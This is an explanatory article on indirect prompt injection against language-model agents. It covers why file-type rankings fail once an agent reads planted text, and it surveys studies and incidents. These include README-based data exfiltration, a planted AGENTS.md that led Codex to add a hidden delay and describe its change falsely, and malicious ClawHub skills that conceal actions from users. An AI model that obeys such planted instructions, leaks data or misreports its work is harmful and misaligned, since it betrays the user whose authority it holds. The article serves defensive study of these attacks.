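# File types and prompt injection: why "safe" formats are no longer safe for language-model agents

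## How did file types come to be ranked by danger, and why was plain text ranked safe?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker places an instruction in text that the model will read, and the model may carry it out. The text can be in a web page, an email or an ordinary document, including a plain text file that contains no program. This conflicts with the older practice in computer security of judging a file by its type. Browsers, mail programs and office software all follow some version of a ranking in which programs are risky, Office documents with small programs inside them are somewhat risky, and plain text is safe.

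A file format, or file type, is the convention by which a program reads a file's bytes. The extension, such as .txt or .pdf, usually signals the format, and Windows uses it to choose which program opens a double-clicked file. An interpreter, in the broad sense used here, is any program that reads input and acts on its content, such as the Windows component that runs scripts or a database server that carries out queries. Notepad, by contrast, does almost nothing with a file except display its characters.

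Many formats fall between a program and a page of text. A Word document is mostly words and layout, but it can also hold macros, which are small programs that Office can run. A macro can read and write other files, download things and start other software. A document can also hold embedded objects, such as a spreadsheet or a second file that opens in a different program when the reader clicks on it. PDFs can carry scripts and attachments too. Anyone ranking formats by danger therefore has to consider what a document might contain as well as what it is for.

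### Chrome's three danger levels

Google's Chrome browser has an unusually explicit ranking, and since Chrome shares most of its code with the open-source project Chromium, anyone can read it. Chromium's *Behavior of Download File Types in Chrome* defines three levels, which determine what the browser does when someone downloads a file of a given type:

- `NOT_DANGEROUS`: the file is safe to download and open, even if the download was an accident. Chrome adds no warning.
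- `ALLOW_ON_USER_GESTURE`: the file could do harm, but probably won't if the user meant to download it and knows the site. Chrome skips the warning when a user action, such as a click, started the request and the browser's history shows a visit to the referring site from before the most recent midnight. It also skips the warning if the user has Safe Browsing (Google's service for checking sites and downloads) turned on, picked "Save link as" from the menu, or started the download from the address bar.
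- `DANGEROUS`: Chrome warns that the file may harm the computer and lets the user keep or discard it. The warning appears even if Safe Browsing has returned a verdict of safe.

A company can set a policy that turns these warnings off for sources it trusts. If Safe Browsing finds a download dangerous, or merely uncommon, Chrome shows that more severe warning whatever the file's type. But the type affects whether Chrome checks with Safe Browsing. Chromium's guidance to its developers is that Chrome should normally send no query for `NOT_DANGEROUS` types, so a low rank tends to remove the check along with the warning.

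Google tells administrators that file types without their own danger level count as `NOT_DANGEROUS`, but Chromium has Chrome send a full Safe Browsing query for types it does not recognise.

The reasoning behind individual ranks is easiest to see in an older Chromium list, the one in use until May 2016, because its developers wrote comments next to many of the entries. On Windows the levels were these:

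| File type | Level on Windows, early 2016 |
|---|---|
| .dll (a library of code that other programs load) | `DANGEROUS` |
| .ini, .cfg (configuration files) | `DANGEROUS` |
| .exe (programs), .bat and .js (scripts) | `ALLOW_ON_USER_GESTURE` |
| .mdb (Access databases), .vsd (Visio drawings) | `ALLOW_ON_USER_GESTURE` |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint files | no entry, so `NOT_DANGEROUS` |
| .pdf | no entry, so `NOT_DANGEROUS` |
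| .txt, .md (Markdown, text with light formatting marks) | no entry, so `NOT_DANGEROUS` |
| .png, .jpg, .gif | no entry, so `NOT_DANGEROUS` |

In May 2016, Parker's code change *Populate download_file_types proto and filter it for each platform* moved the entries into the file that Chrome now uses and kept nearly all the settings. Google updates that file often and sometimes changes the level of individual types. By May 2021, Google had added .svg, a text-based image format that can contain scripts, to the middle level. That level still included .exe but not .pdf, .txt, .md, .docx, .png or .jpg. In its current guidance for administrators, Google classifies all DLL downloads and many EXE downloads as dangerous file types.

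Although an .exe is a program, it ranked below a configuration file, probably because the levels reflect why people download each type as well as the harm it can do. People download installers on purpose every day, and if each one triggered a warning, they would soon learn to ignore warnings. Hardly anyone has a reason to download a .dll on its own. A comment beside .manifest, another type at the top level, gives roughly this reasoning: a file of that name placed next to a program can change which code the program loads, and downloading one into the user's download folder is almost always a mistake.

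In the comments, the developers repeatedly judge a file type by the program that will open it. JavaScript files may open in the Windows script runner with the user's own privileges. Shortcuts "may open anything". A task-scheduler file is probably harmless in most places because Windows has no default program for it, but not if someone saves it into the scheduler's own folder. Several of the entries, including .ini, .bat, .js and .py files, are plain text and open in Notepad. The developers ranked them as risky because on a normal computer another program reads them. The text files at the bottom of the ranking were those with the extension .txt or .md, which no common program would run.

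Two other examples from Chromium's history fit the same reading. A test from 2016 checks that the same .exe file is ranked at the middle level on Windows and `NOT_DANGEROUS` on other systems, since those systems do not normally run Windows programs. PDFs changed rank without any change in the format. An early Chromium list had .pdf at the middle level alongside .html, until a developer with the username palmer deleted all seven PDF-related extensions from the list, which dropped them to the default.

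### Email attachments and Office macros

Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, refuses to send or receive attachments with certain extensions because, Microsoft says, attachments are one of the most common ways of spreading computer viruses. It blocks more than 130 extensions, including those for programs, installers, scripts, shortcuts, disk images and Access databases. It does not block plain text, Markdown, PDF, Word documents or the common picture formats. The filter checks the file's name, so Microsoft suggests that honest senders rename or compress a blocked file to get it through.

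Word and Excel files thus passed both gates, although they could carry macros. For years the main safeguard was a yellow bar in Office with an "Enable Content" button, and attackers learned to write documents that persuaded people to click it. In 2022 Microsoft removed the button for files from the internet. Office identifies these files by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet or other untrusted places. The label contains a zone number, from 0 for the user's own computer to 4 for restricted sites, and ordinary internet downloads get a 3.

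Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out what happens when a user opens a marked file that contains macros:

1. Office checks whether the file is in a Trusted Location, a folder that the user or an administrator has exempted. If so, the macros run.
2. Office checks for a digital signature on the macros. If the computer has the signer's certificate on its list of trusted publishers, the macros run.
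3. Office looks for an administrator's policy. If there is one, it settles the matter either way.
4. Office checks whether the user opened this same file before the change and pressed "Enable Content". If so, the macros run, because Office still treats the document as trusted.
5. Otherwise Office blocks the macros and shows a red banner, which has no button to enable them.

A user can still remove the mark by opening the file's Properties window and ticking "Unblock". The change, which applies only to Office on Windows, reached Microsoft's main update channel on July 27, 2022 and the slowest business channel in January 2023. Publisher followed in February 2023 and Project in August 2024. A file keeps the mark only on disks that use the NTFS file system, and a file that arrives through the OneDrive sync program never receives it.

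Macro blocking refined the old ranking by taking into account where a file came from as well as what it contained. But a file's origin mattered only if the file contained a macro. When Office blocks the macros in a downloaded document, the user can still read all of the text.

### What scanners and file cleaners look for

Lists of extensions are easy to use but crude, so organisations usually add tools that examine a file's contents. The oldest of these is the signature-based antivirus scanner. A signature is a pattern that analysts have extracted from a known malicious file. It can be a fingerprint of the entire file, a distinctive run of bytes, or a rule that combines several such features. The scanner compares each new file with its collection of signatures and raises an alarm if it finds a match. This works well against malicious code that has circulated before but less well against new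 code, so modern scanners also run suspicious files in an isolated environment and watch what they do.

Content disarm and reconstruction protects against malicious files without having to detect them. The tool takes a document apart, keeps the elements its rules allow, typically the text, pictures and layout, and builds a new file from them for delivery. It discards all macros, scripts and embedded objects, whether or not they are hostile. This is a strong defence for a company worried about infected invoices, though it occasionally breaks a useful spreadsheet. The tool keeps the text deliberately because the recipient needs to read it.

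All of these tools rest on the premise that a file is as dangerous as what its usual program will execute. Chromium's rule about which downloads may open automatically comes close to stating this premise, since it excludes files that run arbitrary or harmful code with the user's privileges, or that change the system in ways that cause harm later. Plain text ranks as the least dangerous because a .txt file usually opens in a text editor, which executes nothing. A person might act on a lie in a text file, but security engineers treated that as fraud, to be addressed by training staff, and did not count it against the format.

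### Earlier cases in which text was unsafe

The word "usual" is the weak point in the premise. Well before language models, some programs acted on the plain text they read, and attackers found them.

The best-known case is SQL injection, which Jeff Forristal described in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 1998. Websites commonly store data in a database and fetch it with queries written in a language called SQL. If a site builds a query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a name typed into a form, into a command, the visitor can type text that the database will parse as part of the command. The database might then return other people's records or delete them. The same few characters would be harmless in any text editor. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the application sends the command and the input separately so that the database never parses the input as a command.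 This works because SQL has a strict grammar, so software can identify exactly where a command ends and a value begins.

A CSV file is lines of plain text with commas between the values. Notepad only displays that text, but Excel and similar programs treat some cells as formulas and calculate them. Depending on the program and its settings, a formula can send the contents of other cells to an outside server or try to start another application. An attacker can sometimes plant a formula without sending a file, by typing it into a web form and waiting for someone at the company to export the responses and open them. Neither Outlook's blocked list nor the 2016 Chromium list includes .csv.

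Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, let attackers take over a machine with a string of text and no file. The flaw was in Log4j, a free library that a vast number of Java programs use to keep logs of what they have done. Besides recording messages, Log4j searched them for a special kind of expression and replaced each one with a looked-up value. One sort of lookup could make it contact a server of the attacker's choosing, then load and run code from there. An attacker only had to get a string into a log, and programs log many things that strangers send them, from the name of a visitor's browser to messages in a game's chat window. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The maintainers fixed it by first disabling and then removing lookups in log messages, so the same text could still be logged but Log4j no longer acted on it.

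In each of these cases, the danger depended on both the text and the program that interpreted it. The file extension was usually a good guide to that combination, because nearly everyone opened a given type of file with one of a few well-known programs. It failed when an unexpected program interpreted the text, or when a familiar one did more than its users knew. These exceptions were limited, and an ordinary English sentence was safe in all three cases. A database acts only on valid SQL and a spreadsheet only on valid formulas, so engineers could list the strings that mattered or block the feature that acted on them.

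### Language models and agents

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues the text it is given. Developers train commercial models to follow instructions in everyday language, such as "summarise this report". An agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, sending messages, running commands or taking other actions. When a user asks an agent to deal with a file, the model reads the request and the file's contents as part of the same text.

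Indirect prompt injection exploits this. A third party places an instruction in material an agent reads, and the agent may follow it although its user never gave it. It is called "indirect" to distinguish it from a user typing a manipulative request into the chat. The instruction can be a grammatical sentence, in any language the model can process, in a .txt file that Outlook delivers. The agent that reads it may have access to the user's mail and files.

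## What happens when an agent reads a file, and why does its type stop mattering?

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which developers often call a harness. The model only produces text. The harness passes the user's request to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's text, and returns the results. When an agent "opens" a file, the harness opens it and gives the model some version of the contents.

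### From the file to the context window

OpenAI has documented this process for Codex CLI, its agent for writing and editing software on a user's own computer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, a Markdown file that describes the project:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from OpenAI's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, notes on permissions and the current folder, and the user's request.
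2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a language model works with. The model processes them and produces new tokens.
3. The new tokens contain a tool call, which here is a command to print the README.
4. The harness runs the command and adds the output, the text of the README, to the end of the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which produces either another tool call or a final message to the user.

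An agent can go through hundreds of tool calls in this way before the user gets an answer.

The context window is the single sequence of tokens that the model reads when it produces its next output. After step 4, it contains both the user's request and the README. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the README's text stays in the window in later steps, and the harness sends it again when the user asks a follow-up question. If the conversation grows too long for the window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may still contain some of the README's content.

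A README is already text, so the harness can pass it to the model unchanged. PDFs, Office files and web pages need an extractor, which is software that turns them into text. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's API takes only the text from .txt, .docx and .pptx files and drops any pictures or charts inside them. For a PDF, it sends the model both the text and an image of each page. Developers can choose how detailed the page images are, but the model gets the extracted text either way, according to OpenAI's *PDF files*. For a spreadsheet, the API takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model, so one model may have read the file before the main one does.

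The same file can also reach the model in different forms. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a PDF attached to a message reaches the model as text and images, while a PDF stored among a project's files reaches it as text only. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes a similar split on Amazon Bedrock, where one interface gives Claude the page images only if the developer has turned on citations. A three-page PDF takes about 7,000 tokens with the images and about 1,000 without them. A security team therefore can't tell from the .pdf extension alone what the model will receive.

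### What drops out on the way

Chrome and Outlook start with a file's extension when they assess its risk, but a language model may never see the extension. In the forum thread *Responses API now has expanded file input types*, a developer reported that OpenAI's interface seemed to use the file name to detect the type without passing the name to the model, and that the model did not seem to recognize the input as an attachment. This is one person's observation of one product. In Codex, the model requests README.md by name, so the name is in its context window. But the name is only a few more tokens, and nothing in the agent loop checks it against a ranking of dangerous file types before the model produces its next step.

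Information about where the file came from is often lost too. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to files from the internet so that programs such as Office can check for it, but a command that prints a file returns the file's text without the label. An email tool might return the sender's address with the message, but the address then becomes part of the same text as any claims in the message about who wrote it.

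Extracting the text can also lose the layout and the distinction between visible and hidden text. A person reading a Word document can tell a heading from a footnote and does not see text formatted to be invisible. An extractor that keeps only the characters may output headings, footnotes and hidden text as the same kind of plain text.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this loss of structure in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They had 13 models summarise 100 web pages, each containing a different planted instruction. Every model got four versions of each page: the plain text, the HTML source, the web server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. They checked the 5,200 runs by hand and found that the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with snapshots and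 0.2% with full responses.

Many of these instructions sat in parts of the page that visitors don't see, and Khodayari and colleagues think the page's structure made them stand out. Once an extractor has stripped out that structure, they look like any other text. Errors also explain part of the difference, because the HTML and the full responses were too long for some of the models. 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the full-response runs ended in errors. The snapshots make a better comparison with plain text because only 3.5% of those runs failed, so errors probably account for little of the drop from 3.9% to 1.1%.

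### Role markers

Role markers give the model one kind of hint about where text comes from. The software that builds the prompt inserts these special tokens to label each part of the context window as standing instructions, the user's words, the model's own output or a tool's output.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the markers back to a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they got, so a model given a sum to work out might reply with another sum. Users found that they could get an answer by laying out the prompt like a script, with a labelled line for the user and an empty labelled line for the assistant. Developers later replaced these typed labels with special tokens that their own software inserts. Over time they gave the markers more uses, including signalling how far the model should trust each piece of text.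 Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has an authority level, and the model should use these levels to settle conflicts. The model is supposed to use a tool's output as information without following any instructions in it.

A role marker is one more item in the sequence, and it affects the output only because developers trained the model on examples in which text after a user marker was a request and text after a tool marker was information. This training makes the intended response more likely but doesn't guarantee it for text unlike the examples. The marker doesn't block anything, whereas the operating system on a shared computer stops a user without permission from opening the payroll file, whatever the user types.

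Ye and colleagues tested how well models pick up on the markers. They built role probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role it has assigned to each token. To train the probes, they wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers in turn. Since the words stayed the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then put users' messages from 200 real conversations behind a tool marker. The messages still sounded like a user's, and the probes mostly registered them that way despite the marker. Across four open models, the probes gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never got more than 20%.

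All four models were mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), so the largest commercial models may do better. Also, a probe measures how a model represents text, not how the model will act on it.

In many cases the marker doesn't even separate the file from the request. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's published sample requests, the document and the question about it share one user-role message. A file's role depends on how the harness loads it, not on its format. As Bolin describes, Codex loads several of its bundled Markdown snippets as developer messages, which outrank the user's own. The README in the user's project is also Markdown, but it arrives as tool output.

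### One sentence in four formats

Suppose that a one-page note about a company's parking rules contains a sentence asking that any summary of the note end with the word "marmalade". Someone saves the note as a text file, a Word document without macros, a PDF and a picture, and emails all four to an employee, who asks an agent to summarise them. The ordinary defences would report the following:

| Format | Extension list (Outlook's) | Macro scanner | Malware signatures | Content disarm | What reaches the model |
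|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .txt | Allowed | Nothing to scan | No match | Keeps the text | The sentence, as text |
| .docx | Allowed | No macros | No match | Rebuilds the file and keeps the sentence | The sentence, as text |
| .pdf | Allowed | No macros | No match | Rebuilds the file and keeps the sentence | The sentence twice, as text and in a page image |
| .png | Allowed | Nothing to scan | No match | Re-saves the picture, with the sentence still legible | A picture of the sentence |

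The last column assumes OpenAI's handling of files and a model that can process images.

All four tools worked as designed. There is no macro to find and no known malicious pattern to match, and content disarm is supposed to preserve the words. The sentence itself isn't hostile, and in another setting the employee might want the agent to follow it. Many companies have templates that require every summary to end with a reference number or a confidentiality notice. The employee's agent should follow the sentence only if its author has the authority to direct that agent, and none of the four tools checks this.

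The format still affects whether the sentence reaches the model. If the author had put it in a picture inside the Word document, OpenAI's extractor would have dropped the picture and the model would not have received the sentence. But once the sentence is in the context window, the model may act on it, whatever the file's format. The summary might end with "marmalade", mention the odd request, or leave it out.

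### The 2023 argument that text becomes code

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier research on prompt attacks had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that companies were connecting models to search engines, email and documents, which put strangers' text into the prompt. Because a model may take instructions from any part of its prompt, a stranger who can get text into it can do some of what the user can do, without access to the user's account or computer. The paper describes processing untrusted text in such a system as analogous to executing arbitrary code, which means running any program the attacker likes.

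The researchers built mock assistants on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching, fetching pages, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not affect real systems. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code. The planted text steered the models, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat's filter stopped certain prompts when a user typed them but missed them when a web page contained them.

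These demonstrations established that text in a page or email could redirect a model, but not how often it would, because they included no count of failed attempts. The models are also now several generations old. With Copilot, the effect depended heavily on the surrounding material and was much weaker when the planted text was part of a larger software project.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

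In SQL injection, which looks like the same problem, a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form. Engineers largely solved it with parameterised queries, but in December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory body on computer security, warned against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to look for a complete solution.

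A database engine treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, and parameterised queries rely on that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so the request to summarise a file and a sentence inside the file are both just earlier tokens. Developers can mark the file's contents as data, train the model to give them less authority, or try to detect planted instructions. But according to David C, all of these try to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have. Prompt injection may therefore never be eliminated in the way that SQL injection can.

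David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to their CV, asking the system to approve it for interview. A parser has nothing to reject, because the request is text like the rest of the CV.

Processing everything as tokens doesn't by itself rule out a strict separation between data and instructions. A computer's processor handles only bits, yet engineers have built strict separations on top of it, and a model could in principle learn to treat one part of its input purely as data. But it is hard to guarantee that it always will. An engineer can inspect a database's code and establish that a value never becomes a command, but can't do the same for behaviour that a model has learned from examples. The probe readings from Ye and colleagues suggest that current models separate data from instructions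 only loosely. David C says only that it is "very possible" that complete mitigation will never come.

Ordinary documents pose a problem that databases don't, because users sometimes want the agent to follow the instructions in them. A README often contains installation steps, and the agent needs to follow them if a user asks it to set up the project. An agent that refused every instruction in a file would be useless for this kind of work.

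### Does a model "execute" text?

Unlike a processor, which carries out any valid instruction it reaches, a model may or may not follow an instruction it reads. In the test by Khodayari and colleagues, even when models read the plain-text version of a page, they did not follow its planted instruction in about 96% of runs.

Harder tests give much higher rates. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, ran 2,000 attempts against each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They counted an attempt as successful only if the reply visibly did what the planted text asked, and 800 attempts (40%) succeeded on Qwen and 569 (28%) on Gemma. They had replaced 53 failed attempts on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with strengthened versions that worked, so these rates don't estimate how often a typical file would succeed. The results still show why Gupta and Tembey treat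 the presence of an instruction and the model's compliance as separate events. Khodayari and colleagues also found six cases in which a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it.

A low success rate gives limited protection because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 3.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts worked would be 1 − 0.961<sup>50</sup>, or about 86%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a close copy of a sentence that failed once will probably fail too, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 3.9% if the attempts differed enough.

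The harm also depends on what happens after the model complies. The worst the parking note can do is give a summary a silly ending. A sentence in a file can delete records or send a message only if the harness has a tool for doing so and runs the model's call to it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. David C says the potential harm is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Without tools, the injected text can do harm only through the user, who might believe a false summary or follow a malicious link. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to produce both.

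Planted text resembles a deceptive letter more than a program, because its effect depends on the reader. A letter asking an accounts clerk to change a supplier's bank details does nothing unless the clerk believes it, and the loss then depends on which payments the clerk can make. Before agents, security engineers could treat such letters as fraud and leave them to staff training. Now an agent may do the clerk's job and handle every incoming letter without supervision.

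The comparison with code fits best when the agent can run commands on a computer, as Codex can. The model may turn a sentence in a file into a command, which the harness then runs, so reading a plain text file can lead to code execution. Codex limits the damage with a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, but the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Bolin points out that tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

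### The confused deputy

David C thinks it may be better to see prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem and stop treating it as a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Suppose the compiler on a shared computer may write to the billing log but ordinary users may not. A user can make the compiler overwrite the log by naming it as the output file.

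An agent with access to an employee's mailbox is in a similar position when it reads a stranger's file. The stranger can't send mail from the employee's account, but a sentence in the file might get the agent to do so. The file can pass every traditional test and still cause this, because the weakness is in the agent, which uses the employee's authority to do what a stranger wants.

The compiler can be fixed because it can establish who made the request, so its programmer can make it check whether the user who named the output file has permission to write there. An agent's next action depends on the whole context window, and the developer's instructions, the user's request and the file may all influence it. Often there is no single requester whose permissions the harness could check. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that the confusion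 will happen and to limit what the system can do when it does.

The term applies only when the deputy holds some authority that the attacker lacks. A summary that ends in "marmalade" involves no such authority, and a false summary from a chatbot without tools is better described as deception. The term does fit the recruitment system that reads the CV, because the system has a say in who gets an interview and the candidate doesn't.

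## What harm has been documented through plain text and Markdown files?

Most published evidence on text files comes from experiments in which researchers planted an instruction and watched an agent follow it. The main exception is ClawHub, a public registry where, in early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious packages built around Markdown files. To judge either kind of evidence, it helps to know what the agent was supposed to do with the file.

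### Files to read and files to obey

Some text files are reference material. An agent can use a README to explain what a program does without following any instructions in it. Other files exist to direct the agent. Software teams use AGENTS.md, a Markdown file, to tell coding agents how to work on a project, such as which conventions to follow. A skill file contains directions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as making slides. These files are useful only if the agent follows the instructions in them.

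Training a model to treat files as information, or scanning files for instructions, doesn't help against a malicious skill file, because skill files consist entirely of instructions. The defender has to find the bad instructions among the good ones, as Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject*. In one of their examples, a skill for editing presentations has the agent upload a backup of every file to a certain server. The agent should follow that instruction if the server belongs to the user's employer, but not if it belongs to an attacker, who would then have the user's documents.

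Stricter defences have the same problem. Some fix the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, but people install a skill so that it can change the plan.

A README can be either kind of file. It becomes one to obey when the user asks the agent to install the program.

### Private files leaked through a README

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, tested agents on installation tasks of this kind. They built ReadSecBench from 500 READMEs for real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, split evenly across five programming languages. One researcher edited the setup or requirements section of each README to include an instruction to send a private file from the user's computer to an outside server. Two others checked that the addition looked plausible in context.

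Kao and colleagues mainly targeted Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had access to a terminal, the user's files and the network. For each experiment, they drew 200 of the READMEs at random, and they repeated it with three different draws. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the outside server, which they ran.

The agent leaked the data in up to 85% of runs. The rate stayed high across programming languages and wherever the instruction appeared in the file, and the agent also followed instructions on pages that the README linked to. In a small test with seven trials per condition, it copied or uploaded the file in six trials but emailed it in only one. Kao and colleagues think the agent had learned to treat email as risky but had not learned to treat equivalent file operations the same way.

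They also tested four other models in a simulated environment, where the models called a function that would have leaked data in between 46% and 79% of runs. No data left the computer in these runs, so the figures aren't comparable with the 85%. Among four complete agents, only Anthropic's completed the theft. OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, found the right file and issued a working command, and the data stayed private only because its sandbox blocked the outgoing connection.

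All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates say little about how often a current agent would comply.

Human readers did no better. Kao and colleagues recruited 15 people from a European university, all of whom had used README files before, and asked each to review three altered READMEs. None of the 45 reviews identified the planted instruction as suspicious. Reviewers noted nothing odd in about half of the reviews, mentioned only grammar or awkward phrasing in 40%, and expressed vague unease without finding the cause in the rest. However, the researchers had asked for suggestions to make the files clearer and deliberately did not mention security, so the result is good evidence about casual readers but weak evidence about security reviewers.

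Some models reviewed the files better than people did. When asked simply whether a README was safe, GPT-4o flagged 90% of the altered files and none of the originals, but it caught only 30% when the instruction was behind a link. Kao and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried was reliable, which is fair for linked instructions but rather harsh for instructions in the file itself.

### A planted AGENTS.md

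Agents follow instructions in a README only for some tasks, but Codex always treats AGENTS.md as trusted guidance. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, exploited that trust.

The team set up a small program that used a malicious library (code borrowed from elsewhere) that they had written themselves. When the library ran inside Codex, it created an AGENTS.md file in the project. The developer in the scenario had asked Codex only to change a greeting. Codex followed the planted file, added a five-minute delay to the program, and did not mention the delay when it described its work. It also left a comment in the code instructing any model that summarised the change to omit the delay, and the summary omitted it. A developer would have had to read the changed lines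 to see the delay.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. On August 19, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attack requires a malicious library that can already run code.

OpenAI is right that the text file gave the attacker no new access to the machine, but the attacker did gain the agent's cooperation. Codex wrote the change and gave a false description of it to the developer, who trusted the tool. The case is therefore weak evidence that a text file can break into a computer, but better evidence of how much an agent will do once someone has tampered with its instructions.

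### Skills and the ClawHub registry

A skill is a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and other resources. The agent normally keeps only the names and descriptions of its installed skills in the context window, and loads the full instructions when a task seems to need them. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI support the format.

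OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, also uses skills. It runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands, change files and use the network. Its users get most of their skills from ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, and no skill marketplace linked published skills to a verified identity.

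On February 2, 2026, two companies published warnings. *From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026), published by the password manager company 1Password, described the skill that was then the most downloaded on ClawHub. The skill offered help with Twitter, and its overview began with a "required dependency" and links for installing it. The links led to a page designed to get a command run on the user's computer. The command set off a chain of downloads that ended with a macOS infostealer, a type of malware that collects saved passwords, browser sessions and access keys. The chain also removed the quarantine label that macOS puts on downloaded files, its counterpart to the Mark of the Web, so that the system's built-in malware check would not scan the infostealer.

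The other warning came from VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines at once. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) analysed more than 3,000 OpenClaw skills and reports that hundreds looked malicious. A single account had published 314 skills, all malicious, with names that suggested finance trackers, social media tools and automatic updaters. No antivirus engine flagged the one called "Yahoo Finance", because it contained almost no code. Its instructions told users to download and run a program from elsewhere, which many engines did recognise as malware.

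Estimates of the number of malicious skills vary widely. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the security company Koi found 341 in its first audit and later raised the total to 824. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that another company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by February 5. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, found 49 that were likely malicious. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the security company Snyk's count of 76 and adds a much larger survey of its own. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched two other registries.

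| Count by | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, early 2026 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 | 1.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and another registry | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub, April 2026 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other registries, January 2026 | 157 | 0.2% |

The researchers used different definitions and searched at different times. The two largest surveys also applied strict criteria, so both will have missed some cases. Zhao and colleagues used a scanner to pick out 2,473 candidates and then reviewed each one by hand, while Liu and colleagues counted only cases that showed malicious behaviour in a test environment.

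A few prolific accounts also distort the shares. Two accounts published 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, so the percentage on any given day depends heavily on whether ClawHub has removed those two yet. That makes it a poor measure of how many skill authors are dishonest.

These are counts of files, not of people who lost passwords or money. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated download figures to push their skills up the rankings, so those figures can't reliably show how many people had losses either. The Twitter skill may also have been less popular than it appeared.

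### Which of these skills were prompt injection?

A malicious skill can work in three ways, and only one of them is prompt injection.

Some skills bundle ordinary malware. Liu and colleagues found one named math-calculator that was described as an arithmetic tool but contained a script that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The script would do the same if a person ran it without an agent, and a conventional scanner can examine its code.

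Other attacks rely on persuading a human. According to VirusTotal, the 314 skills from one publisher contained setup instructions for users to download and run something. Criminals have long used the same trick on web pages and in emails. It could have worked here even if the agent never read the Markdown file.

The third kind, indirect prompt injection, directs the agent. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) sorted 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found only 12 (1.7%) whose main target was the agent. One dictated the agent's replies and prohibited explanations, so that the user would not learn what it was doing. Another rewrote the agent's purpose. A third changed the agent's settings so that every new session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

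The most common kind of skill, 607 of the 703 (86.3%), had instructions that demanded a fake prerequisite, as the Twitter skill did. Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on who runs the command. If the user pastes it into a terminal, the attacker has deceived a person, but if an agent reads the instructions and runs it, the attacker has used prompt injection, because the user asked for help with Twitter and not for the extra program. Guo and colleagues classify these skills by their contents, which don't show who ran the command, so the share that worked through prompt injection could be as low as 1.7% or many times higher.

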